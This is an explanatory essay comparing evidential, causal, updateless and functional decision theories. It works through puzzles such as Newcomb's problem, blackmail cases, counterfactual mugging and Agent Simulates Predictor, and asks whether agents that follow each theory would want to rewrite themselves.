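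Yudkowsky and Soares retell the problem on a household scale as XOR blackmail, named after the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two statements is true. The letter demands $1,000 and concerns a termite infestation that would cost $1,000,000. Nobody who pays on receiving this letter has termites, but only because the sender never writes to a would-be payer whose house is infested.

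Isaacs and Levinstein think EDT's mistake is clearer in a case with no blackmailer and no outside predictor. John's captors have tossed a fair coin and will torture him if it landed tails. In each of two rounds he sees a light, which is 90% likely to be red after tails and 90% likely to be green after heads. Whenever it is red, he may pay $1 to make sure that any later light is red too. The captors erase his memory after each round. John sees red, doesn't know which round it is, and is certain that he decides the same way every time. If he doesn't pay, he should be 90% confident that he faces torture. If he does pay, this might be the second round, and the first light might have been red, in which case this one is rigged, or green. If the first light was green, the chance of torture is only 50%. Paying therefore lowers his credence in torture to between 50% and 90%, so EDT recommends it.

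Before the first light, the chance of torture is 50% whatever John's policy is, and a policy of paying only costs him money, so EDT would have him bind himself not to pay. The example depends on how people should update their beliefs when they don't know what time it is, which is disputed. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that on one of the competing views, paying wouldn't lower John's credence at all.

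### Newcomb's Soda

In the cases so far, EDT's advice changes when the agent sees or hears something. Yudkowsky constructed a case in which the agent observes nothing new. Volunteers in a blind trial drink one of two sodas, assigned at random with equal probability. The Chocolate Soda gives them an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and the Vanilla Soda gives them one for vanilla. They then choose an ice cream. Everyone who drank the Chocolate Soda will receive $1,000,000, and everyone who eats vanilla ice cream will receive $1,000. Among earlier volunteers, 90% of those who chose chocolate had drunk the Chocolate Soda, and 90% of those who chose vanilla had drunk the Vanilla Soda.

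With the ice cream in front of it, a follower of EDT calculates:

- Chocolate: 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000
- Vanilla: 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000

If it could commit itself before drinking, its choice of flavour would say nothing about which soda it was going to get:

- Chocolate: 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000
- Vanilla: 0.5 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $501,000

So the agent would pay up to $1,000 to be bound to eat vanilla, but if left free it would eat chocolate. Its evidence hasn't changed, but its choice now indicates something different, because a decision made after drinking the soda can be a symptom of the soda.

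An evidential theorist may protest that deciding early and deciding late are different decisions because they provide different evidence. Yudkowsky replies that a volunteer who eats vanilla receives the same payment whether she decided last week or a moment ago. He adds that anyone who accepts the protest must also let causal theorists say that early and late decisions have different effects in Newcomb's problem. This seems right as a point about consistency, since an evidential theorist who wants to use CDT's instability against it can't excuse her own theory by treating early and late choices as different decisions.

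Yudkowsky also tried the two problems on four friends who had never heard of Newcomb's problem. Three took one box, and all three settled on vanilla, though one said chocolate first. The sample is very small, but it suggests that people who take one box needn't be reasoning as EDT recommends.

### Does the tickle defence help?

Evidential theorists have a well-known reply to cases in which a hidden cause influences the agent's choice. The philosopher Ellery Eells developed a version of it for problems like the smoking lesion. The lesion can make someone smoke only by affecting what she wants or believes. If she notices how strongly she wants a cigarette (the "tickle"), she already has any evidence about the lesion that smoking would give her. EDT then recommends that she smoke.

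Where this works, a follower of EDT no longer wants to rewrite herself, because smoking is the better choice both beforehand and at the time. Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue against EDT, concede that the smoking lesion treats the theory unfairly. If everyone in the population followed EDT and abstained, smoking would not be correlated with the lesion. The problem requires a follower of EDT who lives among people who decide differently, and who knows neither this nor her own desires. They recommend that philosophers abandon the problem. Part of this complaint also applies to Newcomb's Soda, since Yudkowsky had to stipulate that the volunteers can't detect their new desires by introspection.

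The defence doesn't help an agent that has received the blackmailer's message. The researcher is honest, so refusing implies a scandal however much the agent knows about itself. Requiring a choice to be ratifiable doesn't help either, because an agent that is sure it will pay still thinks paying is best. The one exception is an agent that gives zero probability to paying, which refuses because EDT's formula then gives it nothing to compare refusing with. Yudkowsky and Soares draw here on the causal theorist James Joyce's objection that a theory can hardly be correct if its followers do well only when someone else has found the best act and convinced them that they will perform it. Self-knowledge doesn't help with the Yankees bets either, because an infallible announcement links the result to the bet whatever else the agent knows.

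In the original Newcomb's problem, the defence gives a follower of EDT a reason to rewrite itself that it would otherwise lack. If the agent can detect in itself whatever the predictor detected, taking one box gives it no further evidence about box B, so EDT recommends taking both. Before the prediction, the agent would therefore expect to gain as much from rewriting itself as a follower of CDT would.

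### Evidence from acts and evidence from plans

Another possible repair is to have the agent assess whole plans, without any rewriting. The standard formula covers a single choice, and Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, asked how to extend it to an agent that acts and observes many times. They found two natural ways. Let h be everything that has happened so far, a the next act, e the observation that follows, and π the agent's policy for all its later acts:

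**Action-based EDT:** V(h, a) = Σ P(e | h, a) × [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]

**Policy-based EDT:** V(h, a) = Σ P(e | h, a, π) × [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]

Each sum runs over the possible observations, and the V inside the brackets is the value of continuing after that observation. The action-based agent treats only its next act as evidence about what it will see next. The policy-based agent also treats as evidence what it *would* do in later situations that may never arise. The two agree when only one choice is left. CDT has only one extension, because intervening on a future act gives the agent no evidence about its next observation.

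Action-based and policy-based evidential agents act differently in an example about toxoplasmosis, where a parasite attracts its hosts to cats and has unpleasant side effects. The agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and later it may or may not meet a kitten. Both evidential agents would decline to stroke the kitten, since stroking it would be evidence of infection. The action-based agent draws no conclusion from this until it meets a kitten, so it sees the doctor. The policy-based agent reasons at the outset that it would leave a kitten alone and is therefore probably healthy, so it skips the appointment. A causal agent sees the doctor and strokes the kitten, which is the most rewarding combination.

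Assessing whole policies can therefore give an evidential agent more opportunities to reassure itself, and it doesn't cure the instability either. Everitt and colleagues allow only time-consistent policies, meaning that at every later step the agent will still judge the planned act to be best, given what it has seen by then. They note that this stops a policy-based agent from planning something bizarre in case of rain in order to make rain less likely, since it wouldn't go through with the plan once it rained. For the same reason, it can't plan to take one box after seeing the contents. When they let their agents look inside the opaque box first, both evidential agents decline, just as in Isaacs and Levinstein's version. The causal agent doesn't mind looking, because it will take both boxes anyway.

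The agents can also pay $300,000 for a contract that fines them $2,000 if they take both boxes. The causal agent signs if the prediction has not yet been made, while the evidential agents see no need to. Both kinds of agent spend money or give something up to control what they do later, but in different circumstances. An agent with a time-consistent plan correctly foresees what it will do, but may still wish it were going to do something else.

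### Son of EDT

To get what it wants, an EDT agent has to become an agent that no longer reassesses its policy in light of new evidence. When it rewrites itself, it judges each policy it could install by how good it would be to learn, given what it knows at that point, that it had installed that policy. It installs the best one, and its successor, son of EDT, follows that policy whatever it later observes. If the rewrite comes early enough, son of EDT takes one transparent box, backs the Yankees, refuses the blackmailer and eats vanilla.

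Son of CDT would make the same choices in those cases, provided that it too was installed early enough. The two successors differ over what was already settled when the agent rewrote itself:

| | Son of CDT | Son of EDT |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor examines the agent after the rewrite | One box | One box |
| The predictor examined the agent before the rewrite, and the agent didn't know the result | Both boxes | One box |
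| The agent already knew what was in the boxes when it rewrote itself | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| Retro Blackmail, with the researcher holding the original code | Gives in | Refuses |
| Newcomb's Soda, drunk before the rewrite | Vanilla | Chocolate |

The second row includes the case where the predictor worked from the agent's DNA, since installing a one-box policy is good evidence that the predictor foresaw one-boxing. Likewise, in Retro Blackmail, an agent that decides to install the patch learns that the researcher almost certainly expected it to and therefore won't attack. EDT therefore recommends installing the patch, which CDT would pay to avoid.

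Meacham considers an agent whose first beliefs include the contents of the boxes. Even if this agent could bind itself at the start of its life, EDT would recommend taking both boxes, and the agent would end up poor. He denies that this counts against EDT in the way that Newcomb's problem counts against CDT, because this agent never expects one-boxing to make it rich. It always believes that box B is empty, so that taking one box would yield nothing and taking both would yield $1,000. If box B is in fact empty, the agent is right about these payoffs.

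One might object that the predictor is known to succeed 99.9% of the time, so a committed one-boxer could expect a fortune. Meacham replies that if the agent doesn't know those odds, the objection merely exploits its ignorance. If it does know them, its certainty about the box conflicts with what it knows about the chances, and we should expect such an agent to do badly. This reply persuasively defends the agent's consistency. It also shows that son of EDT depends on what the original agent knew, and can't use a policy that would have been better from a position of greater ignorance.

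The last row of the table shows a disadvantage of son of EDT. It acts on every correlation between the rewrite and the past, including those that causal theorists think an agent should ignore. After the soda, choosing to install a preference for vanilla is bad news, just as choosing vanilla itself would be, so the agent installs a preference for chocolate. Similarly, if a lesion present from birth influenced which policies people adopt, son of EDT would abstain from smoking for life. The agent might avoid this, as the tickle defence suggests, by noticing the lesion's influence before it chooses a policy. But if the agent could also notice whatever an early brain scan had detected, the rewrite would no longer be evidence about the scan, and son of EDT would also take both boxes in the second row, much like son of CDT.

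Son of EDT, like son of CDT, depends on when the agent rewrites itself. An agent that rewrites itself the day before the blackmailer's message arrives will refuse to pay. If it waits until an hour after the message arrives, it will install a policy of paying, because paying is by then evidence that there is no scandal.

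## How does the demand for stability lead to updateless and functional theories?

An agent that pays to bind itself to a policy gets the policy's benefits minus the price of binding. If it would follow the policy without being bound, and predictors could foresee this, it would get the same benefits without paying. An agent that always acts as it would have bound itself to act also doesn't need to anticipate the problem, whereas a follower of causal decision theory (CDT) who first hears of Newcomb's problem when she faces the boxes has missed her chance to bind herself.

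Arbital gives an example of what binding oneself can cost. Before the prediction, a follower of CDT pays an assistant $100 to threaten to shoot her unless she leaves box A behind. Afterward, she gladly pays another $100 to send the assistant away. If the predictor foresaw this, box B is empty and she goes home with $800. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that whenever an agent would be right to commit itself in advance, it would also be right to predictably act as if it had.

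This principle isn't obvious. Someone who has bound herself can't reconsider, but someone who is only following a policy can still take the other option, and may expect to do better by taking it. A theory on which she should still follow the policy has to assess options differently from CDT and evidential decision theory (EDT). Soares and Fallenstein identify two changes. The first is policy selection, in which an agent chooses a whole policy by its prior, rather than a single act by its current beliefs as in CDT and EDT. The second is the use of logical counterfactuals, in which the agent considers what would follow if its decision function gave a certain output, rather than what would follow if its body moved in a certain way, as in CDT.

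### Choosing a policy by the prior

A policy assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. Policy selection has two steps:

**Choose:** the policy π with the highest Σ P(o if π) × U(o)

**Then do:** π(s), where s is whatever the agent has observed

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o, and P is the agent's prior, its credences before any observation. The observation s appears only in the second step, where it determines which part of the policy the agent carries out. Because s doesn't affect which policy is best, such theories are called updateless. They can still differ in how they interpret the "if".

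Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the change with ordinary blackmail, a simpler relative of Retro Blackmail in which the researcher reads the code that the agent is actually running. She will release her virus only if she is confident that the agent would then pay her $100 million to avoid losing $150 million. Once the virus is out, paying is $50 million cheaper than refusing, so followers of both CDT and EDT pay. The researcher knows this and attacks. Judged by the prior, the policies compare differently:

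- Pay if attacked: she attacks, and the agent loses $100 million
- Refuse if attacked: she doesn't attack, and the agent loses nothing

An agent that selects policies therefore refuses. The researcher reads the policy as part of the code, so the policy causally affects her decision, and a causal reading of the "if" is enough to justify refusing.

The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. In a smaller version by Yudkowsky and Soares, a blackmailer demands $1,000 to stop a program that will otherwise publish a secret, which would cost the victim $1,000,000. If there is a 0.09% chance that she wrongly expects a refuser to pay, refusing costs $900 on average, while an agent that would pay is always blackmailed and loses $1,000. If the chance of error were 0.11%, refusing would cost $1,100 on average, so the agent would pay.

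With the lower error rate, an agent that refuses to pay will still occasionally get the letter. It then loses $1,000,000 to save $1,000, knowing that the blackmailer has made a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this because agents that refuse still do better on average. Causal theorists think the average no longer matters once the letter has arrived.

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) point out in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* that both parts of the change are necessary. An agent that compared policies but updated on its observations first would gain nothing. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, for example, it would see a full box B and take both boxes, as a follower of EDT does.

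An updateless agent still responds to evidence. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the computer engineer Wei Dai describes an agent that must predict the colour of each ball drawn from an urn of five red and five white balls. It scores best on average by stating the proportion of red among the remaining balls, which is 1/2 at first and 4/9 after one red ball. The agent can choose this policy before the first draw and never revise its prior, yet make the same predictions as an agent that updates after every ball. The two methods can recommend different actions when what the agent would do after one observation affects what it observes, or its payoff in another case.

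### Counterfactual mugging

Dai's other main example is a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. A trustworthy predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. The coin has landed heads, and the agent must decide whether to pay.

Assuming a perfect predictor, the prior values of the two policies are:

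- Pay after heads: 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950
- Refuse after heads: $0

An updateless agent pays. With these amounts, it would pay even if the predictor were inaccurate, as long as being disposed to pay raised its chance of getting the $10,000 after tails by more than one percentage point.

Followers of CDT and EDT refuse to pay because they know that the coin landed heads, so paying would neither cause a gain nor be evidence of one. But if they had heard about the game before the toss, and before the predictor examined them, both would have spent up to $4,950 on a binding commitment to pay.

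In most of the earlier cases, a defender of policy selection can point to actual outcomes. An agent that leaves box A behind when it sees a full box B gets a million dollars, and blackmailers usually leave a known refuser alone. Here the agent that pays ends up $100 poorer. The predictor made no mistake, and the agent knows that the situation in which it would have received $10,000 did not occur. It is like someone paying off a lost bet whose odds she would gladly have accepted, but which she was offered only after she had lost.

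This makes the case a clean test. The only reason to pay is that paying was the best policy as judged from the prior. Anyone who thinks a choice should serve the agent's interests as it now sees them will refuse. But a theory that recommends refusing gives its followers a reason to bind themselves before the toss, so it can't be stable. The sons of CDT and EDT would pay if the agent installed them early enough, but refuse if it installed them after seeing heads. An updateless theory removes this dependence on timing by judging every policy from the same prior.

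### Choosing the output of a function

Policy selection alone doesn't protect a causal agent from Retro Blackmail. The researcher now has the agent's original code, which no policy the agent adopts can physically change, so the agent still gives in. A causal agent also defects in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, however early it chooses its policy, because the policy is stored in its own machinery and has no effect on its twin's.

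Functional decision theory (FDT) closes the gap by having the agent imagine different outputs of the function it computes. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and its twin to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but if the first showed a different answer *because the sum itself came out differently*, we would expect the second to change too. They say that the behaviour of both calculators "subjunctively depends" on the function that both compute. Likewise, an FDT agent facing its twin reasons that if the function they share outputs "cooperate", both cooperate, and if it outputs "defect", both defect. The agent gets more in the first case, so it cooperates.

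A predictor who models the agent accurately is in the same position as the twin, because part of her reasoning tracks the output of the agent's function, whether she works from the agent's current code or an old copy. The researcher's old copy therefore gives her no advantage over an agent that follows FDT, and the agent refuses her demands.

FDT does not treat correlation alone as dependence. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo. In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion doesn't compute or predict anyone's decision, so a follower of FDT assigns the same chance of cancer to smoking and abstaining, and smokes. FDT therefore recommends both one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the lesion problem, while neither causal nor evidential decision theory recommends both in its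 simplest form.

Yudkowsky also argues that CDT's way of imagining alternatives is the stranger one. A deterministic procedure has only one possible output for a given input, so an agent that considers several choices always imagines some impossible worlds. Normally it doesn't yet know which ones are impossible, but a causal agent that imagines cooperating while its exact copy defects can see at once that this can't happen. Arbital compares this to imagining that 91 is prime. Someone who must do so should at least imagine it as prime on every occasion.

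A causal theorist can reply, as Arbital concedes, that she is only imagining a physical movement changing and has no view about algorithms. This seems a good defence against the charge of inconsistency, but it leaves two coherent ways of imagining alternatives. We need another criterion to choose between them, such as how well agents do when they use each one or whether they would keep using it.

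### How the theories developed

Yudkowsky was the first to arrive at the idea of choosing a computation's output. He called it timeless decision theory, but he had not published it by the summer of 2009, and Dai saw little hope that he would soon. In August, Dai posted an alternative on the online forum LessWrong, drawing partly on ideas already under discussion there. Dai's agent is a program, S, which receives a string X containing all its memories and sensory data and must return a string Y. The world is also a program, which runs S as a subroutine, perhaps in several places. For each possible Y, the agent works out how the world would run if S returned Y on receiving X, and it returns the Y with the highest expected utility. In counterfactual mugging, the world runs S after heads to get the agent's answer, and after tails it runs a prediction of that answer.

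This became known as updateless decision theory. Dai's first version chose an output only for the input actually received, while later versions choose a whole policy. The difference matters when copies of an agent have to coordinate. Suppose two copies receive the labels 1 and 2 and win a prize only if they press different buttons. The best button to press for label 1 depends on the button pressed for label 2, and a policy specifies both choices. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer to select policies, though for simplicity their main formula selects an act.

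Yudkowsky responded to Dai within days in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. Later, in his long 2010 paper, he called a decision procedure reflectively inconsistent if an agent using it wishes it had a different one. He argued that CDT and EDT agents that could rewrite themselves would choose to imitate a timeless agent on a large class of problems.

An agent that follows CDT has reason to replace it, but only with son of CDT, which is part of the way to timeless decision theory. Going the rest of the way requires rejecting the causal account of what depends on the agent's choice, and CDT never gives the agent a reason to reject it.

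In *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion* (2012), the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn gives a different argument for one-boxing, which he had presented at a conference in 2003. He had defended two-boxing since 1976, and still regards himself as a causal theorist. Spohn separates the act of taking a box from the decision that causes it. By "decision" he means the agent's whole state of belief, desire and intention. In the usual causal picture, some hidden factor influences both the decision and the prediction, and two-boxing is rational. Spohn suggests that the decision causes both the act and the prediction. If so, an agent choosing which decision to have should choose to take one box.

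Spohn illustrates the idea by altering the smoking lesion problem. If the *desire* to smoke gave people cancer, through some route other than smoking, a rational person would avoid having the desire, and so wouldn't smoke. Spohn admits that his account has a weak point in Newcomb's problem, where the agent seems to decide only after the prediction. He replies that a rational agent may have been committed to taking one box all along and merely discovers this when it deliberates. His approach relies on ordinary causes, so it needs no logical counterfactuals. But the commitment must exist before the prediction, so the approach seems unable to deal with a predictor who worked from the agent's DNA at birth.

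Yudkowsky and Soares presented functional decision theory (FDT) in 2017 as a single rule to replace both standard theories. They argued for it from precommitment, and also put this argument as a demand that the correct theory endorse its own use. They argued too that a rational agent should never expect free information to harm it, as followers of EDT sometimes do, and that followers of FDT get more utility. They say the other arguments get their force from the argument from utility. If binding or blindfolding oneself were important for getting more utility, they would probably endorse doing so. Self-endorsement therefore matters in their case for FDT mainly as a sign that followers of a theory do well.

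The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reports in *On Functional Decision Theory* that he refereed the paper for a journal and recommended major revisions. He says the editors rejected the paper because it had already been revised once and still had serious problems.

### Six theories on one grid

MacDermott and colleagues classify the theories by the calculations each requires. They begin with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. For each variable, they add another that represents how it responds to its inputs, which produces a mechanised causal graph. The variable added for the agent's decision is the agent's decision rule, which specifies what the agent would do on each observation. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction responds to this rule rather than to the decision itself.

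This also helps to define the version of the problem with transparent boxes. Meacham had to exclude agents that would falsify any prediction. MacDermott and colleagues instead have the predictor forecast what the agent would do *on seeing box B full*, which no agent can make impossible. If she is right 99% of the time, and the agent takes both boxes whenever box B is empty, the prior values are:

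- One box on seeing box B full: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
- Both boxes on seeing box B full: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

Theories can differ in two respects. An updateful theory takes the agent's observations as given and evaluates its act, while an updateless theory evaluates its decision rule without taking the observations as given. A theory may also treat the act or rule as evidence, as a physical cause, or as a logical fact on which other things depend. Combining these gives six theories:

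| Theory | What the agent evaluates | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes, box B full | Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Its act, as evidence | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Its act, as a physical cause | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | Its act, as a logical fact | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | Its rule, as evidence | One box | One box | Cooperate |
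| Updateless CDT | Its rule, as a physical cause | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | Its rule, as a logical fact | One box | One box | Cooperate |

An agent takes one box when the boxes are transparent because it is updateless, and it cooperates with its twin because its theory departs from physical causation. Updateless CDT takes one box in the original problem because the agent's rule physically causes the prediction, even though its act does not.

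FDT and updateless EDT agree in every column. MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since the two seem to disagree only on problems that philosophers consider poorly defined, such as the smoking lesion. They would presumably also disagree on Newcomb's Soda, because the soda influences which rule the volunteer ends up with, which makes the rule evidence about the soda. Outside such cases, an evidential theorist could deal with predictors and twins by becoming updateless, without adopting logical counterfactuals.

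That would be a considerable advantage, because the theories differ in how an agent could learn what it needs to know. An agent using EDT could watch similar agents face the problem and record what they chose and received. An agent using CDT could run an experiment that assigned acts at random, in a way the predictor couldn't foresee. For updateless CDT, the experiment would assign decision rules instead of acts. MacDermott and colleagues know of no experiment, even in principle, that would tell an agent what FDT requires it to know.

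### What if the function had a different output?

None of these authors could draw on an accepted account of logical counterfactuals. Dai assumed that the agent had a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to supply the answers. Yudkowsky called his treatment of similar but non-identical computations somewhat ad hoc. Yudkowsky and Soares called the lack of a satisfactory account FDT's main drawback compared with CDT, and MacDermott and colleagues wrote in 2023 that something like a formal theory of logical causality was still needed.

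Soares and Fallenstein tried two approaches. One was to draw a graph of logical as well as causal connections, then change the output of the agent's algorithm and see what else changed. But they had no general method for drawing the graph. Such a method would have to identify the same algorithm in another programming language or in a brain, and determine how far the change should spread to algorithms that merely resemble the agent's.

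The other approach used formal proofs. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, and for each one looks for a policy that provably leads to that outcome, in standard arithmetic, if the agent's algorithm outputs it. It selects the first such policy it finds. In blackmail, it finds a proof that refusing leads to no loss, so it refuses.

But in logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false. If a program always outputs "low", for example, one can prove that it never outputs "medium", and therefore that *if* it output "medium", the best outcome would follow. The procedure may then recommend "medium" even though "high" would be best. Soares and Fallenstein note that this can't happen when the procedure evaluates its own choice, because if it proved that it would not select a policy, it would select that policy, which is a contradiction. The method still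 needs definite proofs, however, so it doesn't extend to problems that involve chance. Using probabilities instead would mean conditioning on something impossible, which is also why EDT's formula is undefined for acts the agent is certain not to perform.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the agent can't avoid the problem by asking what would happen if it used a different function, because the predictor is modelling the function the agent actually has. To keep her accurate, the agent would have to imagine her predicting as if that function behaved differently, which raises the original question again. They regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical, and point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow from conjectures that may be false.

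CDT is also incompletely specified. Soares and Fallenstein observe that nobody has said precisely how to identify "the agent's action" in a detailed physical description of a machine, and Arbital adds that many philosophers take causal counterfactuals as given. But causal theorists can at least say what sort of experiment would settle a disputed case. FDT gives a clear answer when the other party runs an exact copy of the agent's program, or is stipulated to predict it with a certain accuracy. When the other party only went to the same school and tends to think similarly, the answer depends on how much of her behaviour we imagine changing along with the agent's, which FDT doesn't yet specify.

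## Are updateless and functional theories stable themselves?

An ideal agent that chooses its policy by a fixed prior has no reason to bind or rewrite itself, because it already acts as it would have bound itself to act. The proof is short. It is less clear whether the same holds for functional decision theory (FDT), which lacks a full account of logical counterfactuals, or for any agent that needs time to think.

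### A proof for an ideal agent

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, knew of no published proof that followers of updateless decision theory would keep it, so they supplied one. Their agent chooses once, from all possible policies, the one with the highest expected utility by its prior. Some of these policies involve self-modification. For any such policy π, let eff(π) be a policy that looks the same from the outside but involves no rewriting. Where π has a robot alter its own circuits with a soldering iron, eff(π) has it pretend to, and afterward behave as the altered circuits would have made it behave. The main assumption, "policy fairness", is that policies with the same outward behaviour have the same expected utility. The proof then runs:

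1. Take any policy π that involves rewriting.
2. π and eff(π) have the same outward behaviour, so by policy fairness they have the same expected utility.
3. So for every policy that involves rewriting, another is just as good and involves none. The agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

In counterfactual mugging, for example, an agent could rewrite itself before the coin toss so that it would pay the $100 after heads. But by its prior, paying when asked without the rewrite is worth just as much, so the agent wouldn't spend any money on the rewrite.

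This proof shows that the theory is reflectively consistent, meaning that its followers don't wish for a different one. Strict reflective stability also requires that they approve only successors that use the same theory. The agent in the proof fails this requirement, because it would equally approve a successor that just looked up the same acts in a long list. The proof doesn't require a sensible prior either. It would hold for an agent with absurd beliefs, or for one that ranked policies by how often they had it walk west.

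Demski and colleagues are also dissatisfied with the result because one enormous calculation settles everything, so the agent never has to trust a later self whose choices it can't foresee. Real agents have to do new thinking when they meet new situations.

They therefore also consider an agent that chooses one act at a time, as in Dai's first version and in the main formula of FDT. This agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice. Its memory of the first press is erased before the second, but it knows which press it is making. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability r to pressing red on the other occasion, red is worth $5r and green is worth $10(1 − r), so it presses red whenever r is above two thirds. Such an agent would prefer to become one that chooses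 whole policies.

A stability proof for the act-by-act version therefore has to assume that no such traps exist. Demski and colleagues give one for an agent that knows only that its later choices will follow the same rule, not what they will be. Their proof requires that each self-modification change the agent's response to only one observation. It also requires the agent to value its later choice at least as highly as it would if it already knew what that choice would be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

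### Where timeless and functional theories fall short

An agent that follows Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory still updates on what it sees, so it refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging once the coin has landed heads, though the day before it would have bound itself to pay. A commenter on Abram Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* argues more generally that, by ordinary expected utility theory, an agent offered the chance today to become something that will pay tomorrow should accept, and concludes that reflective consistency forces an agent to be fully updateless. If so, timeless decision theory fails the test that Yudkowsky used against causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT), though in fewer problems.

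The policy-selecting form of FDT is closer to the ideal agent. But the proof by Demski and colleagues uses ordinary conditional probabilities, so it is about updateless EDT. FDT uses logical counterfactuals instead, which makes policy fairness a condition on those counterfactuals. Because policy fairness concerns what the agent expects from each policy, a theory can violate it even in a problem that an outsider would call fair.

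Suppose a predictor will inspect an agent's code tomorrow using a crude checklist that is right 90% of the time and doesn't run the agent's decision function. On a narrow reading of FDT, the agent imagines its function giving a different output while the checklist's result stays the same, so it expects to take both boxes. It also knows that rewriting its code tonight would change what the predictor finds. Rewriting itself to take one box has an expected value of $900,000, compared with $101,000 for leaving its code alone, so it rewrites itself, as a CDT agent would. On a broader reading, the forecast varies with the function's output, and the agent takes one box without rewriting itself. Yudkowsky and Soares clearly intend something like the broader reading, but without a rule for how far it extends, nobody can prove that FDT is stable in general.

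The proof also assumes that the agent has a single utility function over the whole history of the world. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai points out that this excludes "indexical" values, which concern what happens to *me*. Suppose a selfish woman is about to be duplicated. One duplicate, chosen at random, will be able to give up $10 so that the other gets $100. Before the duplication, she wants the chosen duplicate to give up the $10, because she is equally likely to be either one and so expects to gain $45. Afterward, the chosen duplicate cares only about herself and keeps the $10. Updateless theory removes this conflict by assuming that agents have no indexical values, but people seem to have them.

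### Learning mathematics is also an update

An agent with limited reasoning discovers mathematical truths gradually, and a discovery can change what it wants just as an observation can. Suppose the predictor in counterfactual mugging replaces the coin with the trillionth digit of pi. If the digit is odd, she will ask for $100. If it is even, she will pay $10,000 to an agent that would have paid had it been odd. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit favours a policy of paying, as it would with a coin. If it then works out that the digit is odd and lets this influence its choice of policy, it will refuse. Before doing the calculation, it would have given up some money to bind itself to paying.

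An agent can't avoid this by ignoring mathematics, since it needs some to understand the problem. Demski asks what should happen if the bet depends on whether a large number is prime, because there are many quick ways to learn a little about that. Suppose the predictor picks a 100-digit number at random. She will pay $10,000 if it is prime and ask for $100 if it isn't. Paying is then the better policy only if the agent thinks the chance of a prime is above 1 in 101:

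| What the agent has worked out | Chance that the number is prime | Better policy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it treats the question as a coin toss | 1 in 2 | Pay |
| How common primes of this size are | 1 in 230 | Refuse |
| Also that the number is odd | 1 in 115 | Refuse |
| Also that 3 does not divide it | 1 in 77 | Pay |
| That it is not prime | 0 | Refuse |

Any row could serve as an updateless agent's prior, and an agent that chose its policy from that row would afterward be content with that policy. Updatelessness doesn't determine which row the agent should choose.

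### Agent Simulates Predictor

More thinking can also make an agent poorer in Newcomb's problem. In Agent Simulates Predictor, a puzzle from the computer scientist Gary Drescher, the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. The predictor can't run the agent's whole program, but she can reason about it in general terms. The agent can simulate her before it chooses, and so learn whether box B is full. Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more either way, so it takes both. The predictor foresees this and leaves box B empty. The agent gets $1,000, while an agent too slow to simulate her might have received $1 million.

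*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* (2015) makes this precise with agents that act on proofs. The agent looks for a proof that one of its choices yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then nothing, and makes the first choice for which it finds one. The predictor looks for a proof of what the agent will do, and fills box B only if it proves that the agent will take one box. One of the two uses Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. The other uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are strong enough to prove that Peano arithmetic is reliable. The one using ZFC has less time, because it may look only at proofs up to a certain length.

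When the agent has ZFC, it can prove that the predictor will expect it to take one box exactly when it does, because the predictor's axioms are reliable and she has time to trace the agent's whole program. The agent therefore finds a proof that taking one box yields $1,000,000 but no proof that it can get $1,001,000, so it takes one box, which contains the $1,000,000.

When they swap, the agent is the one with time to trace the predictor's program. It proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 if the predictor fills box B and $1,000 if she leaves it empty, and it takes both in either case. The predictor's stronger axioms let her prove in advance that the agent will take both whatever she does, so she leaves box B empty.

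A commenter on the post suggests that two-boxing might be right in the second case, since the agent can't prove from its own axioms that the predictor's axioms are consistent. This defends that particular agent's choice but doesn't resolve the informal puzzle. An agent that calculates the forecast is in the same position as one that sees into a transparent box, and an updateless theory should treat the two alike.

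### Choosing a policy early

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017), the agent chooses its policy before it has thought for long. It uses a logical inductor, a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. If the agent will run the inductor for n steps in total, it chooses its policy after a much smaller number of steps, f(n), such as log n. It uses the rough beliefs it has at that point to choose a policy for using the better beliefs it will have later.

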